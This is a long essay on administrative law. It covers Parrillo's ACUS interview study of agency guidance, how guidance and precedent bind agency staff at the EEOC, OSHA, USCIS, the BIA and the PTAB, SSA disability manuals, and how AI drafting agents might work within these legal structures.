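Parrillo did the research as a consultant to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedures and recommends improvements. Its members and agency contacts suggested the first people to interview, and he asked those people for more names. He followed up one round of these referrals in general, a second round in some fields, and a third only for the EPA and the FDA. Almost half of the interviewees were therefore experts on one of those two agencies. The other six fields were workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation,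 banking, and health programs outside the FDA. About a quarter of the interviewees worked in agencies, all as career officials, and about half worked in industry. Most of the rest came from unions and advocacy groups. The interviews took place in 2016 and 2017 and usually lasted 60 to 90 minutes. They followed no fixed list of questions, because he did not know in advance what would matter.

Interviews can reveal motives and unwritten habits that a survey would miss, but they can't show how common those are. Edward Rubin, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, accepts that limit but is convinced when several people with decades of experience call a practice widespread. That seems fair where officials and industry agree. The finding about officials' good faith needs more caution, since 58 of the 100 interviewees outside government had once worked for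 an agency and may judge former colleagues kindly. The study's eight fields also leave out Social Security and veterans' benefits, and a claimant without a lawyer may have a very different experience from a drug company's.

Parrillo agreed with critics such as Anthony that companies often have no practical choice but to follow guidance, and that officials are sometimes closed to argument. But he found that neither problem is universal, and that a handful of legal and organizational features predict where each will occur. He also found that bad faith is rarely the explanation. Anthony mainly emphasized agencies' intent to bind people, whereas Parrillo traced the pressure on companies mainly to the statutes Congress wrote, and officials' rigidity mainly to demands for consistency and a shortage of time and money.

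### Why companies comply

Companies have a reason to follow guidance when they need an agency's permission. A manufacturer cannot sell a new pesticide until the EPA registers it, and the EPA issues guidance on which safety studies to run and how. No statute or regulation requires the company to run them that way, but an application that follows the guidance moves faster, so companies follow it. Most registrations stay in place indefinitely. An EPA official told Parrillo that a manufacturer can then answer the agency's requests with "thanks, we're not interested." The company and the agency are the same before and after registration, so the need for permission must explain the difference. A person applying for benefits is in the same position as a manufacturer before registration, but usually has far less money.

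Repeated dealings with an agency create a different kind of pressure. An agency typically examines a bank about once a year, under rules so complicated that perfect compliance is practically impossible, so the bank wants its examiners to treat its mistakes as honest ones. A former official of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who now advises companies, recalled an examiner who criticized a bank by citing an article the examiner had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank gave in, saying "we don't want to fight with our examiner."

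Enforcement can also put a provider out of business. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services can exclude health care providers from Medicare and other federal programs, and in recent years had excluded three to four thousand people and firms annually. Two hospitals in Chicago and one in Miami closed soon after being excluded. A provider may have a good argument that the guidance is wrong about the law, but it can't risk testing that argument if losing means closing down.

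Guidance has much less effect where these pressures are weak. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) does not license workplaces and has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit about once a century. Its fines are often between $3,000 and $5,000. A former OSHA official said that the average construction company or manufacturer follows the agency's guidance "not at all."

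Scores of interviewees discussed why companies follow guidance, but only four mentioned that a court might defer to it. The end of *Chevron* may therefore have changed less for companies than the attention it received suggests.

### Why officials refuse departures

This pressure would matter less if officials readily agreed to departures, meaning decisions, with reasons given, not to follow guidance in particular cases. Often they don't, partly because other people want them to be consistent. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer who now represents companies, said that industry complains far more often about reviewers who ignore guidance than about reviewers who follow it too closely. Adam Kushner, who once ran civil enforcement at the EPA, used to tell companies that they might find the penalty policy arbitrary but that everyone got "equal arbitrariness." His reason was that the EPA relies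 on companies to report their own violations, and they are less willing to do so if a competitor might get a better deal.

Advocacy groups, reporters and members of Congress also watch for special favors. One former senior EPA official described colleagues who would tell a company that it was right but they couldn't help. Officials also fear that one exception will bring many more requests. A former division director at the agency that runs Medicare said that word of an exception always gets out, and that career staff believe "saying 'no' to everybody is fair."

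Officials also lack time to consider departures from guidance. Someone who asks for one has an interest in presenting the facts favorably, so the official has to check them and then usually get a superior's approval. The superior is even busier and knows less about the case. A former head of an EPA program office admitted to simply signing the staff's written answers, with no independent way to tell whether they were right.

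High volume makes individual attention even harder. The Army Corps of Engineers decides roughly 45,000 times a year whether the Clean Water Act covers a piece of land. It reduced its guidance to a checklist for its many field staff. According to a lawyer at an environmental group, when the Obama administration issued draft guidance with a different approach, field staff carried on as before because the checklist still reflected Bush-era guidance.

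Many officials also have trouble distinguishing guidance from binding rules. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug center, said that she and others were "always having to correct" staff who treated guidance as binding. A former senior FDA lawyer had that conversation about twice a month, even though every FDA guidance document carried a notice that it was not binding. Most of the staff were not lawyers, and the idea of following a policy unless someone offers a good argument against it did not come naturally to them. Interviewees disagreed about whether scientific training was to blame. One lawyer found the FDA more flexible than the Medicare agency because "science means dialogue." To address the problem, Woodcock put a policy office, staffed partly by lawyers, inside the generic drugs office to train reviewers and step in when companies complained.

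Parrillo also describes managers who back their subordinates because they need to keep them, and companies that don't appeal because they will meet the same official again. Some officials believe that the guidance is right. He considers this the least defensible reason for refusing to listen, because an agency that wants to end the debate on those grounds should make a legislative rule through notice and comment.

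### Principled flexibility and its price

Parrillo proposes to meet the demand for consistency with what he calls principled flexibility. Officials may depart from guidance, but each time they write down the reason, make it available to colleagues and the public, and apply it to similar cases afterwards. He took the idea partly from Strauss, who had suggested treating guidance more like agency precedent.

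In an invented example, a VA manual tells examiners to order a second medical examination only if the first is more than a year old. A supervisor orders one after three months because the first doctor never received the veteran's service records, and writes down that reason. Other veterans whose doctors lacked the records can then get a second examination for the same reason, but veterans who merely dislike the first doctor's opinion can't. The supervisor can use the written reason to answer the charge of favoritism and to limit later exceptions.

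Departing from guidance is hard because somebody has to investigate each request, get approval, write a usable explanation and make sure other officials can find it. Celeste Monforton, a former OSHA analyst, said nobody knew how often the agency's staff departed from guidance because no database recorded it. A former senior FDA official said a company that won a departure in one meeting might get no benefit from it with other staff. Explanations may also have to leave out confidential business information. A company that pays for the research behind a departure may find its competitors using the result for free, which gives it less reason to ask.

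An official who thinks every exception needs a proper reason, but has no time to work one out, will probably refuse the request. A conscientious office can therefore be more rigid than a careless one. Agencies don't have the resources to be flexible about everything, so Parrillo would have them focus their efforts at flexibility on guidance that people feel strong pressure to follow, especially where consistency matters less or where officials are attached to the policy itself.

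### What the Administrative Conference recommended

In 2017 ACUS used the study as the basis for Recommendation 2017-5, which covers policy statements. ACUS called on agencies to give people "a fair opportunity" to argue for a different lawful approach, or for changing or withdrawing the statement. An agency may still order its front-line staff to follow the statement if it keeps that opportunity open, for example by letting a higher official approve a different approach.

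Much of the recommendation concerns wording. A policy statement should say prominently that it does not bind the public, and should name the officials who can consider another approach. It should avoid mandatory language except to describe an existing statutory or regulatory requirement, or to instruct employees in a way that leaves the fair opportunity intact. Employees should not suggest to anyone outside the agency that the statement binds the public.

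ACUS also listed measures for agencies to consider as resources allow. An agency could practice principled flexibility by publishing its reasons for a departure likely to come up again. It could also send appeals to someone other than the front-line official's direct superior, and teach staff that a properly approved departure will not harm their careers.

In June 2019, while Kisor's case was still before the Supreme Court, ACUS largely extended the same practices to interpretive rules in Recommendation 2019-1. It recommended that agencies give people a fair opportunity to ask for an interpretation to be modified, rescinded or waived, and that they never treat a breach of the interpretation as a separate ground for acting against someone. ACUS kept the phrase "binding on the public" out of the main provisions because lawyers use it in conflicting ways. For instance, an agency may properly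 write "must" in an interpretive rule when describing what a statute requires, and some lawyers then call the rule itself binding.

The 2019 recommendation recognizes that some interpretations leave no room for alternatives. If an agency has concluded that a statutory term has only one meaning, people can argue that the agency is wrong, but they can't expect it to be flexible and apply a different meaning to them. Agencies can also deal briefly with requests that are repetitive, frivolous or made in bad faith.

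A letter telling a veteran that "the manual bars your claim" would go against this advice. The letter should cite the regulation and say where the veteran can ask the VA to reconsider its reading. An agency could put this in the instructions for an AI drafter, but it has no duty to do so because ACUS's recommendations are not binding either, as ACUS (2017) said when it published the earlier one.

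### Which causes would hold for an AI agent

Parrillo finished his interviews in July 2017, before agencies had language-model agents, so applying his findings to those agents requires inference. Considering each cause separately helps because AI seems likely to weaken some and strengthen others.

AI should help most where officials follow guidance rigidly because they lack time and staff. An agent can read a long submission, compare it with earlier departures from the guidance and draft reasons at little cost. It can't establish facts missing from the file, such as whether a new machine guard protects workers, and a human may still have to approve the result. Suppose an office receives 200 serious requests a year to depart from guidance and spends six hours on each, or 1,200 hours in all. If an agent cut the human work to half an hour per request, the total would fall to 100 hours. But applicants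 have AI too, and if it helped them file 2,400 requests, the office would be back at 1,200 hours.

An agent could record each departure from guidance in a standard form and search all the earlier records before drafting the next decision. This would remove much of the clerical work that principled departures require. The agency would still have to decide which explanations later decision-makers should follow; otherwise, the agent might treat one supervisor's mistake as a precedent.

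**Demands for consistency** would remain, because they come from competitors, Congress and the public. The managers who write an agent's instructions would still have careers to protect, even though the agent does not. The pressure could even grow, because software makes it easy to compare thousands of decisions and find unexplained differences. The simplest way for a manager to prevent those differences is to tell the agent to follow the manual every time. Training on past files would also push the agent toward following guidance, because the files are full of officials doing so.

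**Confusing guidance with binding rules.** FDA staff confused the two in their daily work, even though every guidance document carried a notice that it was not binding. A language model can probably explain the distinction better than many of the FDA's scientists could, but an agent may never see the notice if retrieval gives it only a passage from page forty. Its errors could also spread further than a confused reviewer's, because one faulty instruction would affect every file. A correction would spread just as fast, which is an advantage over repeating the same conversation twice a month, but the agency would have to measure whether it worked.

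Appeals inside an agency should be less awkward when an AI agent wrote the draft, because the manager doesn't have to worry that the agent will resign if overruled, and an applicant may find it easier to challenge a draft than a person. This only helps if the manager can judge the appeal. The EPA program head had no independent way to check answers that human staff had written, and a manager who receives hundreds of fluent drafts a week from an agent could be in a worse position.

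**Commitment to the policy.** An agent's instructions can carry their writer's commitment to a policy, even though the agent itself has no pride of authorship in a manual. Parrillo saw some hope in the fact that sometimes only the political appointees or only the career staff are committed to the policy, so the other group can press them to keep an open mind. That check depends on career staff who handle the cases and can object. Fewer people will be able to object if the agency's leadership sets the agent's instructions and the agent drafts most of the decisions.

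## When guidance and precedent bind an agency's own staff

A VA claims examiner has to follow the VA's manual even though it does not bind the veteran. The VA could require an AI agent that does part of the examiner's job to follow the manual in the same way. Whether the VA should do so depends on where the examiner's duty comes from and what examiners can do when they find that the manual gives a bad result.

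Courts disagree about whether an agency may bind its staff through guidance. In the corn case, the D.C. Circuit asked whether the FDA had left itself and its decision-makers discretion, but did not specify which decision-makers it meant. The Fifth Circuit applied the same test to deferred action for parents and asked whether the officials handling applications had that discretion. The Ninth Circuit and the Federal Circuit have asked instead whether a document binds people or tribunals outside the agency, a test that allows orders binding only staff.

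*Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (Nabavi-Noori, 2022) compares how three agencies use guidance on their own employees. It draws on manuals, court briefs and only twelve anonymous interviews across the three agencies. The officers who decide immigration applications were especially hard to reach, so the account of their attitudes relies mostly on more senior people.

### The EEOC: one reading of the law

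The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates complaints of discrimination at work. Under Title VII, the main civil rights statute on employment, it can issue procedural regulations but not substantive ones, so guidance is its only way to set policy on what counts as discrimination under the statute. In 2012, for example, it issued guidance on when rejecting job applicants with criminal records is racial discrimination.

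The Commission expects investigators to find cause for a complaint whenever its guidance points to discrimination, and two field officials told Nabavi-Noori that investigators do so. Even the General Counsel, who runs the agency's lawsuits, typically follows the Commission's reading. Staff follow procedural guidance much less closely. Investigators often don't consult the manual on timing or model letters, and they run investigations largely as they see fit.

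When staff depart from the guidance on substance, they mostly do so in favor of employees. A supervising attorney said that the field office followed the local federal appeals court when its case law was better for employees than the guidance. Where the guidance went further than the local case law, investigators still followed the guidance. An agent that always ranked court precedent above guidance would refuse to follow the guidance in those cases. Following it is defensible because a finding of cause does not settle the employer's liability, and the EEOC still has to persuade a judge, who considers the question afresh. A letter in which the agent told the employer that the guidance was settled law would be much harder to defend, so the agent should at least flag the conflict.

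Employees can influence guidance before the Commission adopts it. Questions from field offices sometimes prompt a new document, and the lawyers who draft it consider field experience. Nabavi-Noori describes no formal procedure for an investigator who disagrees with adopted guidance. In 2019 the Fifth Circuit struck down the criminal-records guidance because it bound the EEOC and its staff, even though it could not bind Texas, the employer that had sued.

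### OSHA: one way to inspect

OSHA puts more weight on uniform procedure because its inspectors carry out about 32,000 inspections a year. Its Field Operations Manual covers each stage of an inspection in detail. For instance, inspectors must show their credentials whenever they contact managers, employees or union representatives. That instruction fully binds the inspector and requires nothing of the employer, so it's a good example of guidance that an agent could simply obey.

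OSHA also uses memoranda to tell inspectors what its regulations mean, and inspectors follow these interpretations as strictly as they follow the manual. In 1998, for example, the agency interpreted a regulation requiring employers to "provide" toilets as also requiring timely access to them. A pork company later argued that this interpretation had changed its obligations.

Higher-ranking staff have more freedom to depart from guidance. Regional offices can set some of their own priorities, and after a citation, the employer can meet the area director to discuss the citation, the penalty and the deadline for fixing the hazard. But Nabavi-Noori found no clear sign that directors regularly depart from guidance at these meetings. Directors work from the facts the inspector recorded, and the discussion is usually about reducing the fine. If an agent wrote the inspection record using only the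 manual's categories, the facts that would justify a departure might never reach the director, who could approve it.

An employer can appeal to a separate review commission. A former Labor Department lawyer said the commission has historically seen itself as protecting employers from the department, despite a 1991 Supreme Court decision that favored the department's readings of its own safety regulations. Nobody in the study described a similar option for an inspector who thinks a memorandum is wrong.

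### USCIS: discretion inside a manual

Each day, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides more than 26,000 applications for immigration benefits. Its officers must follow the agency's Policy Manual, but the manual "does not remove their discretion in making adjudicatory decisions". Some passages leave officers more discretion than others.

On some points, the USCIS manual leaves officers no discretion. A person who stays in the country unlawfully for more than 180 days and then leaves can be barred from returning for three years, and a stay of a year or more can mean a ten-year bar. Neither the statute nor the regulations settle whether time in deferred action counts toward those totals. Under USCIS guidance, it doesn't, and officers must follow that guidance. By contrast, when an officer decides whether an applicant has "good moral character", the manual lists factors such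 as family ties, education and work history, and leaves the officer to weigh them. An AI agent that used those factors as a checklist would be disobeying the manual, even though it would appear to follow it closely.

Much of the demand for binding instructions comes from staff. Managers worry that different officers will treat similar cases differently, and officers fear being blamed personally if they depart from guidance and the decision goes wrong. An officer who signed an agent's draft would have the same fear.

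Immigration staff have also resisted instructions they disliked. During the Obama administration, frontline enforcement officers and their unions opposed the President's use of discretion to protect people from deportation. Their opposition was political, and it gave individual officers no procedure for questioning an instruction in a particular case.

An employee at any of these agencies can at least complain to a supervisor or ask a colleague how the office usually handles a strange file. An AI agent can do neither unless the agency gives it a way to raise doubts, so telling it to obey "like an employee" leaves out part of what employees do.

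### A test that separates staff from the public

Nabavi-Noori argues that courts should stop treating every order to staff as an order to the public. They should instead weigh four things:

1. *The power the agency would have without the guidance.* If it can already choose whom to prosecute, instructions to staff only make those choices more consistent.
2. *The agency's power over the people affected.* The risk is greater if it can issue binding regulations or if people need its permission.
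3. *The chance to contest the guidance inside the agency.* A supervisor with authority to depart counts in the agency's favor.
4. *The intended audience.* This gets the least weight, because an instruction addressed to staff can still change what happens to applicants.

No single factor decides the result. The EEOC has no clear internal procedure for challenging its interpretations, but it does well on the second factor because it must win in court and can't write substantive rules under Title VII. USCIS does badly on that factor because it controls a benefit that applicants need. It should therefore offer them a real way to contest its guidance.

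The test seems too easy on the EEOC. Its investigators have broad subpoena power and little supervision in using it, and an employer may change a lawful practice just to avoid an investigation. Parrillo's interviews showed how strong such pressure can be. Nabavi-Noori defends the test partly by pointing out that courts already examined agency practice when deciding whether *Chevron* or *Auer* deference applied. *Loper Bright* has since overruled *Chevron*, so only the comparison to *Auer* still holds.

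The designers of a benefits agency's AI agent can do the most about the third factor. They can have the agent pass an applicant's objection to someone with the power to act on it, and they can record what that person did.

### Why an official should follow guidance

Courts use the test to decide when to leave internal instructions alone, but an official who thinks an instruction is mistaken still needs a reason to follow it. In *Internal Administrative Law*, Metzger and Stack (2017) give accountability as a reason. Congress gives power to an agency, and thousands of employees use it. Written instructions let the agency's leaders control how employees use that power, let the public see the policy, and give supervisors something to compare an odd decision with.

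Besides manuals, their idea of internal law includes the agency's structure, such as rules about which decisions an employee must clear with a manager. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be the permissions that determine which drafts it may send on and which it must hold for approval.

Metzger and Stack think lower officials should treat internal law as a "presumptively overriding" reason to act. This reason carries more weight than an ordinary consideration, but an official can set it aside with significant justification. Its force depends on how much authority its issuer has over the recipient, so a manual that firmly binds an examiner can hardly bind a cabinet secretary at all.

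Like Levin, they warn that the courts' test gives agencies a reason to write vaguely. Experienced staff learn where "may" means "must" in practice. An AI agent that reads only the text can't tell, and one trained on past decisions will learn to treat "may" as "must" in those places but can't identify who ordered it.

One worry is that central control of an agency's staff serves whatever aims its leaders have. Nabavi-Noori notes that the first Trump administration used USCIS guidance to narrow the agency's readings of immigration law and make applications harder. Metzger and Stack, writing soon after the 2016 election, expected this objection and replied that internal law also helps officials resist unlawful or excessive uses of power. Their reply is convincing only if some officials know the existing rules well enough to insist that they be followed.

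Emerson, in *The Claims of Official Reason* (2019), starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a binding law rules out some reasons altogether. A judge who must impose a minimum sentence can't go below it, even after reasonably concluding that it is too harsh. Guidance can't rule out reasons for the agency this way. It gives officials a "privileged" reason to follow it, because the person who issued it had a legal duty to carry out the statute. Other officials should presume that the guidance is right and depart from it only when other considerations clearly outweigh it.

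Like ACUS, Emerson would let an agency require frontline staff to follow guidance as long as someone higher up can depart from it. Emerson bases this view more on the duties of public office than on efficient management.

### Eight days late

The 2014 memorandum on deferred action for parents is a useful test of both accounts. It required applicants to have lived in the United States since before January 1, 2010. A hypothetical applicant arrived on January 8, 2010, meets every other criterion, and cares for a seriously ill son who is a U.S. citizen. According to the district court, the procedures gave officers no option to approve someone who missed a criterion.

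On Metzger and Stack's account, the officer should refuse by default. The Secretary chose the date, and if each officer moved it a little, nobody could hold the Secretary responsible for the policy. The son's illness might justify an exception, but the officer would have to explain why it should count here when many other applicants have sick relatives.

Emerson's account also leads the officer to draft a refusal, but it requires that someone above the officer be able to approve the application if the reasons are strong enough. If nobody can, the department has turned the date into a rule without notice and comment. Letting a supervisor trace the refusal to the Secretary's memorandum does much to make the decision accountable, but it doesn't meet Emerson's requirement unless someone could have approved the application instead.

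If a man meets every criterion but his officer simply opposes the program, both accounts favor approval, since the officer's dislike of the policy is not a weighty reason to depart from it. Emerson makes a similar point about the earlier program for people who arrived as children. Its refusal rate may have been low only because officers rarely had reasons strong enough to outweigh the criteria, and superiors did reverse some initial refusals.

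An agent could draft the refusal and attach a short note about the woman's son for a supervisor who can approve an exception. This would follow the memorandum without treating the date as law. If the department had given no supervisor that power, the agent should report the gap, because it couldn't fix it by drafting the refusal better.

### Past decisions that bind, and those that don't

Agencies also bind their staff through decisions in individual cases, but usually only through a small number that somebody has selected.

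Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and appeals from their decisions go to its Board of Immigration Appeals. Most of the Board's decisions are unpublished and settle only the case at hand. A majority of the Board's permanent members can designate a decision as precedent, and the Attorney General can order them to. A precedent binds immigration judges and Homeland Security officers in later cases, unless the Board or the Attorney General changes it or a court rejects it. The Attorney General can also take a case from the Board and decide it personally, and the Board must follow the result.

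USCIS has a separate office that hears appeals for many of the applications its officers refuse. An ordinary decision from that office binds officers only in that case. USCIS leadership can "adopt" a decision, which makes it binding policy guidance for staff. Homeland Security can also publish a decision as precedent with the Attorney General's approval. An adopted decision is therefore both a past case and internally binding guidance, and a document store that allows only one label per text would fail to record one of the two.

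Written decisions often contain dicta, which are remarks not needed to decide the case. USCIS training material describes the Attorney General's dicta as useful but not binding, but Nabavi-Noori reports that lower-level immigration adjudicators treat them as binding in practice. An agent trained on those adjudicators' decisions would probably learn to do the same.

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board hears appeals when examiners refuse patents, as well as challenges to patents already granted. Its decisions are "routine" by default and bind only in their own cases. The Director of the Patent and Trademark Office can label a decision "informative", which means it shows the Board's usual approach, or "precedential", which means it binds the Board's judges in later cases with similar facts or issues. Anyone can nominate a decision, but the Director makes the final choice. These precedents do not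 bind the Federal Circuit, which reviews the Board's decisions.

If a hundred routine patent decisions reach one result and a single precedential decision reaches the opposite, a judge has to follow the precedential one. But a search would probably return several of the routine decisions, and a model trained on all 101 would have seen their answer far more often. Before the agent reads a decision's reasoning, it needs to check whether the decision is designated precedential and whether that designation is current. It should still mention the routine decisions, because the judges who wrote them may have found a good reason to distinguish the precedent, or may all have missed it.

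### Breaking with an earlier position

An agency can abandon its precedents and policies, but it has to do so openly. The leading case is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years the Federal Communications Commission had generally not acted against broadcasters over a single expletive. It changed that policy in 2004 and later found that two live award shows on Fox had broken the rules. The Supreme Court upheld the change 5–4.

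Under *Fox*, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and give good reasons for the new one, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old. It must explain the change more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), which Emerson cites on reliance, the Labor Department had dropped a decades-old position on overtime pay at car dealerships with almost no explanation, and the Supreme Court refused to defer to the new position.

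*DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied these ideas to guidance. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, ended a deferred action program that had protected more than 700,000 people who had arrived as children. The Attorney General had advised that the program was unlawful, and by statute his rulings on immigration law bind the department. The Court accepted that Duke had to follow the legal ruling, but found that she still had to decide how to respond to it. She had not considered ending benefits such as work permits while continuing to protect people from deportation, or that people had started degrees, careers and families in reliance on the program.

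Duke's successor offered more reasons nine months later, but the Court declined to consider them because they were not Duke's reasons when she acted. The Court did not decide whether the original memorandum had been binding guidance, but Nabavi-Noori notes that the Court treated the program as more than a passive choice not to enforce the law, because officials approved individual applications.

An agent must first find the agency's earlier position, which can be difficult. If retrieval misses it, the draft will change the agency's policy without anyone knowing, and *Fox* forbids that. The agent must then check who has the power to make the change. A patent judge can explain why a precedential decision doesn't fit the facts, but can't overrule it, even if the agent has drafted a good argument for doing so.

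Suppose the Board of Immigration Appeals has held for ten years that a certain state conviction does not bar a person from staying in the country, and its members now want to hold that it does. An agent drafting the new opinion should name the old decision, say plainly that the Board no longer follows it, and explain what was wrong with the earlier reading. It should also discuss the hardest question, which is whether to apply the new reading only to later pleas, since some people will have pleaded guilty because their lawyers relied on the old one.

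*Regents* also warns against supplying reasons after a decision has been made. An agent can write several plausible justifications for any result in seconds, which makes it tempting for an official to choose the result first and pick a justification afterwards. The agent should ask the official for reasons before drafting, and mark any it adds as suggestions until the official adopts them.

It is less clear how much an agency must explain when it departs from decisions it never designated as precedent. Courts generally don't treat every staff ruling as the agency's position. But a long run of similar decisions can show a settled practice that people have relied on, so an AI agent should report the pattern and let the official decide what it means.

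### Three roles for an agent

How closely an agent should follow a manual therefore depends on whose work it is doing. A line processor, such as a claims examiner, prepares or makes initial decisions under supervision. An adjudicator with independent judgment, such as a judge on the Board of Veterans' Appeals, decides what the law requires in a case. A drafter for the agency head helps someone who can change the policy.

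| | Line processor | Independent adjudicator | Drafter for the agency head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Follow it | Weigh it as an argument, unless a law makes it binding | Follow it for now, and say when it could change |
| Precedential decision | Follow it | Follow it, or explain why it does not fit | Follow it, or propose overruling it openly |
| Other past decisions | Use as examples | Consider the reasoning | Look for a practice people rely on |
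| Disagreement with guidance | Refer it to a supervisor | Explain it in the decision | Set out the options |

An agent working as a line processor is the closest match to an obedient employee. But if the manual conflicts with a regulation or a controlling court decision, the agent should stop and refer the file. Applying the manual anyway could deny someone a legal right, and quietly correcting the error in one file would hide the problem from the people who can fix it for everyone.

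Adjudicators have only limited independence from their agency's internal texts. A statute requires the Board of Veterans' Appeals to follow precedent opinions from the VA's chief legal officer, though VA regulations free it from the manual. Levin argues more broadly that agencies may bind administrative law judges to guidance. Courts disagree about the legal force of Social Security's hearing manual. An agent working for an adjudicator therefore needs a list of the internal texts that bind that office.

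An agent drafting for the head of an agency can defer too much to the manual, treating it as fixed and never mentioning that the agency head can change it. In Kisor's case, the Secretary, unlike an examiner, could have revised the VA's reading of "relevant", with an explanation, or started to amend the regulation.

An agency should set its agent's role separately for each task, whatever order of authority it trains into the agent. If an agent drafts first decisions as a line processor and then drafts appeals under the same instructions, it would treat the manual as binding at the one stage where the veteran is entitled to a judge who can reject it.

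## Social Security disability claims: the manuals and the AI tools

The Social Security Administration (SSA) tells the judges who hear disability appeals to follow its manuals, just as it tells its examiners, whereas a judge who hears a veteran's appeal can reject the VA's manual. Federal courts disagree about what should happen when an SSA judge does not follow the agency's manuals. SSA has also built some of its instructions into software, and in 2026 it gave staff a language-model tool for searching the rest.

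SSA runs two disability programs, one for people with a work history and one for people with very low incomes and few assets. Together they receive about 2.2 million claims a year, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). The backlog of claims awaiting a first decision grew from 523,000 in 2017 to more than 1.2 million in July 2024, and the wait for a decision from 110 days to 231. State offices, which SSA funds, make the first decision and handle the first appeal. A claimant who loses that appeal can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, then for review by SSA's Appeals Council, and then sue in a federal district court.

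### What binds whom

By statute, a person is disabled only if a severe and long-lasting impairment keeps them from their past work and from any other substantial work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy, as the Congressional Research Service explains. SSA's regulations turn this definition into five questions, which adjudicators usually take in order:

1. Is the claimant working and earning above a set amount? If so, the claim fails.
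2. Is the impairment severe? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does it match, or equal in severity, an impairment on SSA's official list? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Can the claimant still do their past work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can the claimant adjust to other work? If not, the claim succeeds.

The fifth question is about jobs, so the agency needs more than a medical file to answer it. The regulations include tables of medical-vocational rules, known as the grid, which combine the claimant's physical capacity with age, education and work experience. When a claimant fits a rule exactly, the rule "directs" the result. The Social Security Administration's *DI 25025.005 Using the Medical-Vocational Guidelines* (2024) gives the example of a 55-year-old with a high school education and unskilled past work who can do only light work. For that claimant, a rule directs a finding of disabled without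 anyone having to look for jobs.

The tables cover strength, such as how much a person can lift or how long they can stand. They have no rows for "nonexertional" limitations, such as anxiety, poor eyesight and trouble using the hands. If a claimant has a nonexertional limitation, and their strength alone doesn't already lead to a finding of disabled, the adjudicator uses the closest rule as a "framework", which guides the decision but doesn't always settle whether enough jobs exist. For claimants with only nonexertional limitations, the closest rule is Rule 204.00, which adjudicators may use only as a framework.

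Several kinds of guidance rank below the regulations. Social Security Rulings are interpretations and policy statements that the Commissioner publishes. They lack the force of law, but SSA's regulations make them binding throughout the agency. An acquiescence ruling explains how SSA will apply a federal appeals court decision that conflicts with its national policy. Traver notes in *Index to Rulings* that it applies at every level of adjudication, but it applies only in the circuit where the court decided the case, according to the handbook *Social Security Disability Practice*.

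Staff at the Social Security Administration (SSA) mostly work from the Program Operations Manual System (POMS). *POMS Home* calls it "a primary source of information" for processing claims. SSA publishes all of it except data-entry and sensitive instructions. Hearing offices and the Appeals Council have a separate procedural manual, the Hearings, Appeals, and Litigation Law Manual (HALLEX), which SSA introduced in 1990.

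SSA also sends staff emergency messages. NOSSCR (2024), an association of claimants' representatives, lists one from 2024 that forbids adjudicators to cite certain occupations, such as agricultural engineer, in a denial that uses the grid. The message restricts staff but imposes nothing on claimants, who may well benefit from it.

| Source | State examiner | Administrative law judge | Federal court |
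|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security Act | Must follow | Must follow | Must follow |
| Regulations | Must follow | Must follow | Must follow if valid |
| Social Security Ruling | Must follow | Must follow | May give it weight |
| Acquiescence ruling | Must follow for claimants in that circuit | Must follow for claimants in that circuit | Follows its circuit's decision, not the ruling |
| POMS | Must follow | Must follow, in SSA's view | May give it weight |
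| HALLEX | Seldom relevant | Must follow, in SSA's view | Circuits disagree |

Social Security Ruling 13-2p (2013) requires adjudicators at all levels, including judges, to follow POMS, emergency messages and HALLEX as well as the regulations and rulings. SSA has limited means of enforcing this, since federal personnel law restricts its review of judges' decisions. For years some judges granted 10 percent of claims and others 90 percent, though the gap has since narrowed. Advocates told DREDF, a disability rights group, that frontline SSA staff also departed arbitrarily from national policy and were "making up their own rules."

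SSA has almost no agency precedent, which an agent that had learned the usual American ranking of sources would not expect. Gray's *Manual Override?* explains that the Appeals Council handles too many cases to standardize decisions through published precedents. The council processed 166,020 requests for review in fiscal year 2012.

Social Security Ruling 96-1p requires adjudicators to keep applying national policy, even in a circuit whose court has rejected it, until SSA publishes an acquiescence ruling. If SSA decides a claim in the meantime, the claimant can later ask the agency to apply the new ruling, but must show that it could change the result. Critics have long objected that this gives the benefit of a court's decision only to people who can afford to sue. An agent working for a state examiner has no authority to settle that argument, so it should apply national policy as instructed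 and tell a supervisor about the court decision.

The manuals also change often. Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026) reports that SSA updated six POMS instructions on October 28, 2026. One update reorganized the guidance on claimants who can do only some sedentary jobs, while Social Security Ruling 96-9p on the same subject stayed in effect. A search system that favored recent documents would put the new manual text above the 1996 ruling, which outranks it.

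### When SSA breaks its own manual

Under the *Accardi* principle, named for a 1954 Supreme Court case, an agency must follow its own rules until it changes them. Joseph Accardi had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to suspend his deportation, and the regulations required the Board to use its own judgment. He alleged that the Attorney General had already circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" to be deported, and that the list included Accardi. The Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the Board's decision while those regulations were in force, and that Accardi should get a chance to prove his allegation.

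Accardi relied on a regulation, and it is less clear whether the principle covers manuals. The Supreme Court's decisions point in different directions. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), it ruled against the Bureau of Indian Affairs partly because the Bureau had ignored a publication requirement in its own manual. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), it refused to hold SSA to a manual. Ann Hansen had asked an SSA field representative whether she could get benefits as a widowed mother. He wrongly told her no and didn't suggest filing a written application, although SSA's Claims Manual told him to recommend one when an applicant was unsure. She applied about a year later, after learning that she was eligible, and sued for the payments she had missed. The Court ruled against her because the regulations required a written application. It said the manual "has no legal force, and it does not bind the SSA."

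*Hansen* can be read narrowly. Hansen wanted a breach of the manual to excuse her from a requirement in a regulation, and a manual can't waive a regulation's requirements. A claimant who asks only for the procedure in the manual has a better argument.

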